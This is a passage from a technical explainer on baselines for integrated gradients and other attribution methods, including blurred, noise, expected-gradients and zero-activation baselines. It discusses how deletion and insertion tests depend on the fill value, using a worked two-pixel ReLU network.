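Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence into an experiment. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Its weights were identical, and they adjusted only the biases of the first layer to cancel the shift. If m is the shift and w and b are a unit's weights and bias, the new bias is b − wᵀm, where wᵀm is the amount that the shift adds to the unit's weighted sum. The unit then receives

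wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

which is exactly what it received before. The two networks therefore gave the same output for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradients were the same too.

Integrated gradients with a zero vector as the baseline nevertheless gave different maps for the two networks. In the second encoding, the black background has the value −1 and fully white strokes have the value 0. The zero baseline is therefore an all-white image, and fully white strokes can no longer receive any attribution. When Kindermans and colleagues instead filled the baseline image with the lowest pixel value in the data, it was black in both encodings, and the maps agreed.

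They then showed that this rule can also fail. They added a checkerboard pattern to the images, rather than the same number to every pixel, and again adjusted the biases to keep the predictions the same. The maps then differed even with the lowest-value baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in them. In another test, they designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. A person would notice the cat, but, as they point out, a similar distortion in audio or text could be much harder to spot.

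These failures have a simple remedy when we know how the data were shifted. If the baseline undergoes the same shift as the input, the difference between them doesn't change:

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

The gradients along the line stay the same too, so integrated gradients gives identical maps for any shift, including the checkerboard. The lowest-value baseline failed because a uniform image in the new encoding no longer corresponded to the original black page. So one should choose the baseline as a picture and then process it in the same way as the input. A black baseline then stays black when the encoding changes, but black may still be the wrong picture to choose.

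Ancona and colleagues' argument that an all-zero input is neutral in a network without biases also depends on the encoding. Shifting the data generally changes the biases needed to classify every picture identically, so the same classifier may have no biases under one encoding and many under another. Whoever prepares the data chooses which pixel value is zero, whereas the zero of a hidden ReLU unit comes from the unit's own function.

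### When black is the right comparison

A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution even when they are part of the object, such as the black skin of a killer whale. The missingness axiom requires zero attribution for missing features, so it justifies this result only if black pixels are missing features.

Treating black as the absence of content is much more reasonable for an image of a handwritten digit on a black background. A black pixel means the writer put no ink there, and an entirely black image is a blank page. The images on the line from the baseline to the input show the same digit in gradually stronger ink, so most of them still look like digits. A blank page is a natural comparison if we want to know how the ink contributed to the prediction.

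A blank page still isn't perfectly neutral. With ten classes, the model must assign at least one digit a probability of 10% or more, so we should check its score on the blank page.

Suppose the two-pixel picture is part of such a digit, where x₂ = 1 is a spot with ink and x₁ = 0 is an empty spot beside it. The numbers are the same as for the black object on a white background, so a black baseline again gives 1.6 to x₂ and 0 to x₁. This time the result is sensible, because all the credit goes to the ink rather than the empty paper.

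Even for digits, a blank page can't show the importance of a gap. The openings on the left side of a 3 help distinguish it from an 8, and a network may well rely on them. In the two-pixel picture, filling the empty spot with ink lowers F from 1.6 to 0, so the score depends on that spot being empty. To give the gap any attribution, we would have to compare the digit with an image that has ink there.

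## Do blurred, random or sampled images represent absence better?

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the black image. Each fixes one of the black image's faults, usually that black pixels receive no attribution, but most introduce a new fault. Comparing the replacements is also hard, because the usual tests require choosing a baseline too.

### Blur

A blurred baseline is a smoothed copy of the photograph, in which each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it. To a person, a heavily blurred photograph seems to have lost its information, and the baseline doesn't put any single colour at a disadvantage throughout the picture.

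But *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that blur favours fine detail. For example, a row of three black and three white pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours (and counting the end pixels twice) changes the row to 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1. Only the two pixels at the boundary differ from their baseline values, so only they can receive attribution. The middle of a large black area, such as a killer whale's back, would still get almost nothing.

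A wider blur changes more of the black area, but it also brings the baseline closer to a single average colour, and the method then fails to assign importance to pixels of that colour. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, found the same convergence in tabular data, where blurred and constant baselines performed almost identically.

### Noise and the most distant image

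For a uniform noise baseline, we draw every pixel at random from the valid range. Some of the random values fall close to the real ones, and those pixels get almost no attribution. This leaves speckles in the map that come from the draw rather than the network, and a second draw puts them somewhere else.

A Gaussian baseline is the photograph with Gaussian noise added. If the noise is weak, the object is still visible, and the network will probably give the baseline nearly the same score as the original. By completeness, the attributions then sum to nearly zero. Stronger noise hides the object but makes the baseline look less like the training data.

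The most distant image sets each pixel to whichever end of the range is farther from its real value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, which rules out accidental matches. In the two-pixel network, the black object on a white background, (0, 1), gets the baseline (1, 0), where F is −0.8. The attributions add up to 1.6 − (−0.8) = 2.4, and each pixel gets 1.2.

Both pixels now receive credit, which neither a black nor a white baseline achieved. But the baseline (1, 0) is a white object on a black background, and the image most distant from a photograph resembles its negative, which keeps the original's outlines. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* rejects the most distant image as a baseline for this reason. In the two-pixel example, a third of the total attribution comes from the unit g switching off, although g contributes nothing to the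 original picture's score.

### The maximum entropy baseline

Blur and noise look empty to people. The maximum entropy baseline is supposed to be empty by the network's own standard. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. H is 0 if the network is certain of one class and highest if all classes are equally likely, which means 10% each for the ten digits. To find the baseline, software adjusts the pixels of an image step by step in the direction that raises H. One search is enough for each network, because the result doesn't depend on the picture that we want to explain.

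If the search succeeds, the output is neutral for every class at once. But a neutral output doesn't make an image empty, as the altered photograph of a microscope showed. Equal probabilities also aren't neutral in Hentschel's sense if some classes are more common than others.

### Averaging over many baselines

A single noise image leaves speckles because the result depends on one random draw. We can instead draw many baselines, run integrated gradients with each and average the attributions. In the two-pixel picture, the object's attribution was 0 with a black baseline and 1.6 with a white one, so the average is 0.8. Averaging keeps the method from missing pixels of one colour, because a pixel may match some baselines but is unlikely to match them all.

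Expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, does this with training images:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ],  x′ ∼ D,  α ∼ U(0, 1)

E is an average, D is the distribution from which the baselines are drawn, and α is a random position on the line between baseline and input. In practice, software draws k pairs of x′ and α, computes the expression in brackets for each pair and takes the mean. If D is the training data, every baseline is a real photograph, but the blends of baseline and input are not.

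Averaging also changes what the attributions explain. They now add up to F(x) minus the average of F over the baselines, so they explain how the picture differs from a typical one. Suppose half of the training pictures show a black object on a white background, (0, 1), and the other half show a white object on a white background, (1, 1). For the input (0, 1), the baseline (0, 1) gives both pixels an attribution of 0, while the baseline (1, 1) gives the object 1.6 and the background 0. On average, the object gets 0.8 and the background gets 0.

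Yet making the background black lowers F from 1.6 to 0, so the score does depend on it. The background gets no credit because it is white in every picture. This attribution is a good guide to what distinguishes this picture from the others, but a poor guide to what the score depends on.

Expected gradients also needs more samples than integrated gradients before the sum of its attributions settles near the value that completeness requires. This is because, with 500 samples, integrated gradients computes the gradient at 500 points on one line, while expected gradients computes it at one point on each of 500 lines.

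Yang and colleagues add that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. A likely reason is that a random training photograph has a different background, which makes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) large there. They group the training images by the network's outputs and take baselines only from the input's own group. But images in the same group may well show the same kind of object, in which case the attributions omit much of the evidence they share.

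### An early comparison

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), the best-known comparison of these baselines, used Inception V4, 1,000 correctly classified photographs and 500 samples per method. Its main test, ablation, removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how quickly the score for the correct class falls. A faster fall suggests that the network relies on those pixels.

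Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A second test removed a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about the same on it, and only slightly better than a random map. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place.

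The comparison didn't identify a best baseline, and it wasn't quite fair because a constant baseline needs fewer samples than a distribution does. Using 500 samples may have been more than enough for the constant baseline but too few for the distribution.

The results also didn't carry over to tabular data. Haug and colleagues tested four attribution methods on five datasets, including spam emails and card fraud, by replacing the highest-ranked features with random noise. With uniform noise or the most distant record as the baseline, the methods often did little or no better than a random control. Gaussian noise and averages over training data generally did well, though no baseline was best everywhere. The researchers suggest that the first two did poorly because uniform noise produces implausible records and the most distant record may be an outlier.

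Looking at the maps cannot replace such tests. In an example from the 2020 article, a network was trained on images of handwritten digits that had been altered so that the shade of grey in the top left corner encoded the correct answer. The network relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector produced a map that traced the digit and looked more convincing, but expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner.

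### The test needs a baseline too

An ablation test must fill in the pixels it removes, and that fill is itself a baseline. The two standard versions of the test are deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the full image and replaces pixels with the fill, most important first. It adds up the network's output after each step, and a low total indicates a good attribution. Insertion starts with only the fill and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

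A linear model is enough to show the problem. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂ and x = (0.5, 1), so f = 2.5. The table gives the output after each of the two deletion steps, and the total.

| Fill | x₁ removed first | x₂ removed first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | x₁ first |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | x₂ first |

With a black baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so x₁ ranks first. With a mid-grey baseline, it attributes 0 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, so x₂ ranks first. In a deletion test, the baseline that matches the fill scores best. This holds for any linear model and any constant fill, because replacing a pixel with the fill lowers the output by the amount that integrated gradients attributes to that pixel when the fill is the baseline. We therefore can't use deletion to determine which baseline is right.

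Because real networks aren't linear, a baseline that also serves as the fill has an advantage but won't necessarily score highest. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* uses its own baseline as the fill, on the grounds that a fill should contain as little information as possible. On a small network for handwritten digits, the maximum entropy baseline scored 0.321, against about 0.27 for the best of the established baselines. On a second digit network, a single-colour version led narrowly, with 0.542 against 0.531 for zeros. On ResNet18, a larger network, Gaussian noise scored slightly higher, with 0.451 against 0.445.

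One way to reduce the effect of the fill is to remove the pixels from the training images as well, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. The retrained network has then been trained on images that contain the fill. But if two features carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the retrained network can use the other. Removing the first feature then barely lowers accuracy, so an attribution that correctly identified it looks wrong.

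### How much the fill changes the ranking

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how the fill affects comparisons between attribution methods. They prove that, in a linear model with a zero fill, the best ranking orders pixels by weight times value. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both produce this ranking. So do occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, and RISE, which covers parts of the image with many random masks.

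They then consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it, and conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, now score best. This conclusion seems to contain a sign error. In the example above, adding the average noise of 0.5 to x₁ first raises the output from 2.5 to 4, while adding it to x₂ first raises it only to 3. The order that puts the smaller weight first therefore has the lower deletion total, which is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. Their broader point still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, whereas with a zero fill it also depends on the pixel values.

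Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50. They repeated the deletion test with different fills for the deleted pixels, including zeros, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one fill to another, so anyone could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable fill.

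Insertion gave a much steadier ranking, but the steadiness comes from a bias towards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. The test starts with an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still unlike the training data. Deletion starts with a real photograph and collects most of its score on more ordinary images. Insertion was also less steady on a vision transformer than on the ResNet50.

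Another proposal is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Yang and colleagues evaluate their method with such a measure. Picard and colleagues tried a difference like this with a wider range of fills, and the ranking still depended on the fill.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove the information in the pixels it replaces and keep the image within the network's training distribution. They measure the first property by how far the network's logits fall as the fill covers more of the image. They measure the second by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image.

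None of the existing fills did well on both measures. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the image farthest from the training data, and those that kept it close left more information in it. The network also confidently classified images made only of fill, for most of the fills tested. The logit measure is rather crude, since adding the same number to every logit changes their average but not the class probabilities.

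A generative model can produce more realistic fills by replacing the removed region with plausible content. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow, so the evidence remains. If the test removes the dog, the generative model fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky".

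Their own baseline uses feature visualisation, a technique that searches for an image with a chosen effect inside the network. The search minimises

‖a(x′)‖²

where a(x′) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. If it reaches zero, the output layer receives nothing and the logits consist only of its biases. To keep the image from turning into arbitrary noise, the search treats it as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at the average for the dataset and adjusts only their positions. The resulting images varied widely among the nine networks they tried, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

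This baseline removed more information than existing fills while staying closer to the training data. Part of that success follows from how it was made. The distance measure uses the network's own features, and, as Picard and colleagues note, an image with zero activations can't be much farther from the training data than the size of the smallest training activations. The search also makes only the complete image empty, so a piece of it pasted into a photograph during a test may not contribute zero.

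### A healthy version of the same scan

Medical images allow a test that needs no fill, because doctors can mark the diseased region. Geiger and colleagues used such annotations to evaluate counterfactual baselines, which show the same patient's scan without the disease. One of their methods for generating these baselines compresses the scan into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded scan is healthy. The other adds noise to the scan and uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to rebuild it as a healthy one.

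The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region. Lower values are better, and the last row gives the best result for a single generated scan.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (zeros) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White (ones) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
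| Generated healthy scan | 72% | 85% | 60% |

The generated scans did best on all three datasets, but they beat the next-best baseline by only two percentage points on chest X-rays and five on brain MRI. Most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. Black was the second-best baseline for brain MRI, where tumours mostly appear as bright areas, and it clearly beat an average over training images.

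Healthy scans from other patients didn't work nearly as well. Averaging over 50 of them put 82%, 92% and 74% of the attribution outside the region on the three datasets. The generated scans therefore seem to work better largely because they match the individual patient.

Some of that advantage could come from the generator instead of the classifier. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives more weight to the pixels that a generator changed most, and both generators changed pixels inside the marked region 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it. A generator that had learned where disease usually appears would improve the map even if the classifier relied on other areas. Geiger and colleagues also compared the maps with the plain difference between the two scans, 87% to 97% of which fell outside the region. So the classifier's gradients contribute something, but the experiment doesn't show how much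 of the improvement is due to them.

The quality of the generated scans also varied. Geiger and colleagues measured how far sets of images lie from real healthy scans in the classifier's internal features. For chest X-rays, the distance was 414 for diseased scans, 348 and 388 for the two sets of generated scans, and 21 between two sets of healthy scans. By this measure, the generated X-rays were only a little closer to healthy scans than the diseased X-rays were. The first method did much better on brain scans, where the distance was 291 for its generated scans and 1,240 for diseased ones.

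In another experiment, they added tumour-like shapes to healthy brain scans, so the untouched originals were exact counterfactuals. The maps became gradually worse as the baseline moved from the original towards the generated scans and then to black. This supports the claim that a closer counterfactual is better, although the formula already guarantees zero attribution outside the added shape when the counterfactual is exact.

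Nobody has yet produced an image that contains no evidence for any class, stays within the network's training distribution and doesn't depend on the picture being explained. A generated healthy scan deliberately keeps the patient's anatomy and removes the evidence for only one disease. Picard and colleagues constructed an image meant to be empty for all classes, but they had to define emptiness using activations inside the network rather than pixel colours.

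## Why is zero easier to defend for a rectified neuron than for a pixel?

Picard and colleagues searched for an image that leaves a network's last hidden layer at zero. We can also use zero activations directly as the baseline, without finding such an image. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) defend this for networks of rectified linear units, arguing that a positive activation encodes a feature that exists in the input, so "zero activations represent missingness of features".

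Zero doesn't represent absence in a pixel, because a black object is still present. A defence of zero activation therefore has to identify a difference between a hidden unit and a pixel. Some of the obvious arguments don't, because they can also apply to pixels. A rectified unit often outputs zero, zero is its lowest possible output, and a zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. But if the encoding uses 0 for black, every black pixel also has the lowest possible value and adds nothing to those sums, and black is common in many kinds of image.

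### Arguments that also hold for black pixels

A ReLU's zeros are exact, so researchers can count them without choosing a cutoff. Glorot and colleagues found that half of the activations were zero at random initialisation, and training often raises that share. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) measured several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, throughout training and found that 62% of activations were zero on average, with a high of 93%. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reported shares of roughly 50% to 95%, with many layers above 70%.

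The share of activations that are zero varies with depth. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) measured four layers of a ResNet-18 that had a fifth of its weights removed during training. Zeros made up 29% of the activations in the first of these layers and 65.5% in the last. Replacing the ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, brought the share below 1% in every layer, so the exact zeros come from the rectifier. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) also found that units are active less often in deeper layers, in three of the four networks it tested. Transformers can have even more zeros. According to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), the active share in trained transformers with ReLUs falls far below the half that is typical at initialisation. The inactive units can still be useful, since they may be active for other inputs.

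A rectified unit often outputs zero, so later layers have received that value many times in training. This may be why, in the convolutional networks tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting groups of activations to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages. But how often a value occurs doesn't determine whether it means that something is missing. Black pixels are common in MNIST, where most of each image is black background, and in photographs taken at night, while pixels close to white are common in photographs of snow.

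Being the lowest possible value doesn't make zero a representation of absence either. For example, zero is the lowest possible blood sugar reading, but it is also the most alarming.

A unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, because its weight is multiplied by zero. This argument seems stronger, but an input can add nothing to a sum and still matter a great deal if its other possible values would have changed the sum. For example, the black object in the two-pixel picture, x = (0, 1), adds nothing to the sum inside h, since −1 × 0 = 0. A white object would add −1, which would switch h off and lower the score F from 1.6 to 0.

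### What the zero of a unit stands for

A better argument for zero starts from the neuron's threshold. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) describes the older McCulloch-Pitts neuron, which outputs 1 (active) if its weighted input exceeds a threshold and 0 (inactive) if it doesn't. A ReLU keeps the inactive state but replaces the single active state with a graded one, so its output grows as the weighted input rises further above the threshold.

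In the two-pixel network, many different pictures fall short of the threshold of h = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.2).

| Picture (object, background) | Sum inside h | h |
|---|---|---|
| Black on black (0, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| White on white (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Light grey on a slightly lighter grey (0.8, 0.95) | −0.05 | 0 |
| White on black (1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| Black on white (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If we draw both brightnesses at random from 0 to 1, h is zero for 68% of pictures. The output layer receives the same value of h for all of these pictures, so h = 0 means only that the picture did not contain enough of the pattern "background brighter than object".

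A pixel value of 0 is one point on a scale of brightness, and 0.01 means almost the same thing, whereas a rectified unit's zero is more like the absence of a detection. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) gives the example of a measured input, a rotation angle that runs from −π to π. An angle of 0 describes one specific arrangement of the equipment, so an input of zeros still contains information.

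A black pixel can also cover more than one case, because a camera records every amount of light below its sensitivity as black. But black is still useful evidence for a network that detects dark objects, because it shows that the object is dark. The first layer can turn this evidence from a zero into a positive activation. Since h has a negative weight on the object, its activation is positive when a dark object is in front of a bright background.

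The table also shows why we should qualify the statement by Khakzar and colleagues that if a neuron is at zero, its features do not exist in the input. The light grey object at 0.8 is slightly darker than its background at 0.95, but h is still 0. So a zero means that the unit did not detect the pattern, which may still be faintly present in the picture. This matters less for explaining the network's behaviour than for describing the picture, because later layers get no trace of the faint pattern through h.

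Khakzar and colleagues also argue that networks tend to represent infrequent, and therefore informative, features by infrequent activations. We can check this against the measured shares of zeros, since an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If a unit is at zero 62% of the time, a zero carries 0.7 bits and the fact that the unit is active carries 1.4. At 93%, the figures are 0.1 and 3.8. But at 29%, the share in the first layer of the ResNet-18, a zero carries 1.8 bits and activity only 0.5. These shares are averages over many units, and the calculation ignores how strongly a unit is active. Still, it suggests that a zero is closer to being uninformative in deep layers than in early ones. *Compressing DMA Engine* offers a possible reason, which is that units in deep layers learn to respond to features of particular classes and so remain at zero for other classes.

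A baseline should occur in ordinary use but be easy to tell apart from a real value. The threshold also eases the conflict between these two tests. A unit that a researcher has set to zero is indistinguishable from one that was already zero, but this does little harm because in both cases the later layers receive no sign of the pattern.

### The small network from its hidden layer

We can now apply integrated gradients to the hidden units of the two-pixel network instead of its pixels. For the black object on a white background, the activations are (h, g) = (0.8, 0), and the baseline is (0, 0). The output F = 2h − g has a constant slope of 2 for h and −1 for g, so the calculation takes two lines:

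attribution of h = (0.8 − 0) × 2 = 1.6

attribution of g = (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0

The total is 1.6, which equals F at the picture minus F at the baseline, as completeness requires. The unit that detects a dark object on a bright background gets all the credit, and the unit that detects the opposite pattern gets none. For a white object on a black background, the activations are (0, 0.8), so h gets 0 and g gets −0.8.

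The result doesn't depend on how the pixels are encoded. The next table compares three encodings of a black object on a white background, with the first layer's weights and biases adjusted so that the network's scores don't change. For each encoding, a baseline of zero is applied first to the pixels and then to the hidden units.

| Encoding | Object pixel | Background pixel | h | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
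| Brightness (black is 0) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Darkness (white is 0) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Brightness minus 0.5 (mid-grey is 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

The pixel attributions change with each encoding because "zero" refers to a different picture. The hidden activations don't change, because the adjusted first layer cancels the effect of the encoding before its units apply the ReLU.

Like the black object, g receives zero attribution because its value minus the baseline is zero. An active g would also have lowered F, as a brighter object would have. But the black object is part of the pattern that the network scored, while g = 0 means that a different pattern, a bright object on a dark background, was absent. We would normally explain a photograph's classification as "dog" by the dog in it, not by the absence of a fire engine.

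The object could have been white against the same white background, which would be an ordinary picture with a score of 0. In this network, though, no picture can make g active while h stays at 0.8, because the background can't be both brighter and darker than the object. In larger networks, units with opposite effects can be active together, so the inactivity of one may matter more than its attribution of zero suggests.

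Sarpong and Commey warn that with a zero baseline for inputs, attributions conflate "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". The same confusion occurs in a hidden layer, but it is less harmful there because a rectified unit with a nonzero activation has at least detected something.

### Why a silent unit has a Shapley value of zero

Khakzar and colleagues support their choice of baseline with a short proof about the Shapley value from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the change in the output when that unit is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the units could be added. They treat the units of one layer as the players, set absent units to zero, and prove that any unit whose activation is already zero has a Shapley value of zero. They call such a unit "dead", although many researchers reserve that word for a unit that is zero for every input.

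The proof uses the fact that each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias. If a unit's activation is 0, adding it to a group of other units leaves its value at 0, so the next layer's sums and the output don't change. This is true for every group the unit could join, so its average effect on the output is also zero.

The two units can join in either order. In both orders, F rises from 0 to 1.6 when h joins and doesn't change when g joins. The Shapley value is therefore 1.6 for h and 0 for g, the same as with integrated gradients.

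The result is correct, but it doesn't show that zero means absence. The proof never uses the ReLU and works for any baseline. If the baseline for a unit were 0.3, a unit with an activation of 0.3 would have a Shapley value of zero, and so would a black pixel with a black baseline. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) proves this general property, the missingness axiom, for input features by working layer by layer. A feature equal to its reference value contributes zero in the first layer and therefore in every later one. Khakzar and colleagues state their result on the condition that zero activation is the baseline for missingness, and the argument for that condition has to come from the ReLU's threshold.

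### Rewriting the network without changing it

A hidden unit's zero is less arbitrary than a pixel's in another way. Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. An explanation of hidden units shouldn't depend on which of these networks training happened to produce, at least when they differ only in how they express the same computation.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two such changes, which researchers have long known about. We can reorder the units in a hidden layer, as long as each keeps its own connections. We can also divide the weights into a unit by a positive number and multiply the weights out of it by the same number. The bias has to change along with the incoming weights. The second change works because, for any c > 0,

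ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z)

For example, we can multiply the incoming weights and bias of h by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h* = ReLU(10x₂ − 10x₁ − 2)

F = 0.2h* − g

For the black object on a white background, h* is 8 instead of 0.8, and F is still 1.6. The size of an activation therefore has no fixed meaning. But h* is zero for the same pictures as h, and with a zero baseline its attribution is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, the same as before. Reordering the units doesn't matter either, since a baseline of all zeros is the same in any order.

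Any other fixed baseline would give two different explanations of the same network. With a baseline of 0.3, the original unit gets 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1, while the rescaled unit gets 0.2 × (8 − 0.3) = 1.54.

Inverting pixel values or subtracting their average changes which intensity zero represents. We can't invert a rectified unit this way, because the rule above fails for negative c. If z is 2, ReLU(−z) is 0, whereas −ReLU(z) is −2.

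This stability gives zero an advantage over other constants, but not over every baseline. A unit's average activation over the training data also remains a consistent baseline under rescaling, because it scales with the unit's activations. However, the average usually means the unit has detected a moderate amount of its pattern, so it represents absence poorly.

Zero needs the threshold as well as stability to represent absence, as units that use tanh, a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1, show. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for tanh. We can instead flip the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the network's output. Zero stays in place under this change too. But for a tanh unit, zero is the midpoint between two opposite responses, and only one value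 of the weighted sum produces it, so it doesn't mean that the unit failed to find anything.

### Can an offset move the zero?

One objection is that the zero of a hidden unit is just as movable as the zero of a pixel. We could add 5 to the output of h and subtract the effect from the bias in the next layer:

h′ = h + 5

F = 2h′ − g − 10

The score is the same for every picture, but a silent unit now has the value 5. If we keep zero as the baseline, that unit gets an attribution of 2 × 5 = 10, even though it has detected nothing.

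But h′ is not the output of a rectified unit. The flat part of a ReLU is at 0 by definition, so no choice of incoming weights and bias will make a single unit output 5 for everything below its threshold and more for everything above it. Someone could still add the 5 afterwards, but then the baseline should also move to 5, and h would get 2 × (5.8 − 5) = 1.6 as before. Zero is defensible because it is the ReLU's output on the flat part of the function, where the output stops depending on the input, not because the number itself is special.

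When the encoding changes, we can adjust the baseline to match for pixels too, but this only preserves the original baseline image, which may have been a bad choice. For a rectified unit, the same adjustment preserves the state in which the unit did not detect its pattern.

A more serious difficulty is that reordering and rescaling may not be the only changes that preserve a network's function. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), they preserve the function of every ReLU network, and they are the only such changes for some networks but not for others. The known changes may also not cover every way of writing the same function, according to *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026).

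The two-pixel network has such an alternative. We can replace h with two other rectified units,

k = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 1)

l = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

and write the score as F = 2k + 2l − g − 2.4. For pixels between 0 and 1, k + l − 1.2 always equals h, so every picture gets the same score as before. For the black object on a white background, k is 2 and both l and g are 0, which gives 4 − 2.4 = 1.6.

Zero is a poor baseline for this version. With k, l and g all at zero, F would be −2.4, but the lowest score any picture can get is −0.8. The attributions are 4 for k and 0 for the other two, which add up to 4 rather than 1.6. The unit k is active for every picture except a white object on a black background, so it hardly detects a pattern. The unit l outputs zero exactly when the background is brighter than the object by 0.2 or more, so a zero from l indicates that the pattern is present.

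Integrated gradients on the pixels would give the same results for both versions, because it depends only on the function from input to output. Goh and colleagues count this property, called implementation invariance, among the method's strengths. Attributions to hidden units lack it, as they should if we want to know how this particular network produces its score, because the two versions calculate it differently. But this means the ReLU alone can't guarantee that zero means absence. The units must also work as detectors that are active when their pattern is present, and whether they do depends on what the network learned.

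### The cost of explaining with neurons

Moving the baseline into the hidden layer means that an explanation gives attributions to hidden units instead of pixels. An attribution of 1.6 to the background pixel is easy to understand, even if the number misleads. The same attribution to the unit h is informative only because we can read its pattern from its weights. In a trained network, a unit in a deep layer combines many units from the layer before, which in turn combine others, so nobody can read its pattern from its weights in the same way.

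A unit's meaning therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers look for the images that activate the unit most strongly, or generate new ones that do. Khakzar and colleagues use generated images to interpret their top-ranked units. If that interpretation is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if the attribution is correct. For example, a unit with an attribution of 1.6 may have detected a bird's eye or something else that activates it in a similar way.

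A zero-activation baseline is also harder to inspect than a black image, which we can at least look at. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* requires a baseline to come from the data distribution and to be physically intuitive, so that a reader knows what the model's input is being compared with. In the two-pixel network, the hidden state (0, 0) stands for every picture in which the two pixels differ by at most 0.2, which is 36% of pictures if we draw the brightnesses at random. In a layer with thousands of units, there may be no picture that leaves every unit at zero.

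A hidden-layer baseline also doesn't settle which pixels were important. To get from units back to pixels, we have to divide h's activation of 0.8 between the object and the background, and that division again depends on which picture we choose as the baseline.

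## How are neurons scored against zero activation, and what have such scores shown?

To score the neurons of one hidden layer, we split the network at that layer. The first part, A, turns the input x into the layer's activations, A(x). The second part, G, turns those activations into the output, so the full network is F(x) = G(A(x)). We can then apply an attribution method to G, treating the activations as its inputs.

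### Integrated gradients from zero activation

With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, integrated gradients gives unit j the score

Aⱼ(x) × ∫₀¹ [∂G(αA(x)) / ∂aⱼ] dα

where aⱼ is the j-th input of G. The factor in front is the unit's entire activation, because the unit starts from 0. Software approximates the score in four steps:

1. Run A on the input and record the activations.
2. Multiply all of them by 0.1, then by 0.2, and so on up to 1.
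3. Run G on each scaled set and compute the gradient of the output for every unit.
4. Average each unit's gradients and multiply the average by its recorded activation.

The picture never changes, so no darkened copies of it pass through the network. By completeness, the scores add up to G(A(x)) − G(0). G(0), the output when every activation in the layer is zero, depends on the biases in the later layers. If it is far from zero, the scores don't add up to the prediction, a problem discussed in the next section.

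In the two-pixel network, G is linear, so we can make the calculation less trivial by adding a final unit that outputs only the part of the score above 0.4:

R = ReLU(2h − g − 0.4)

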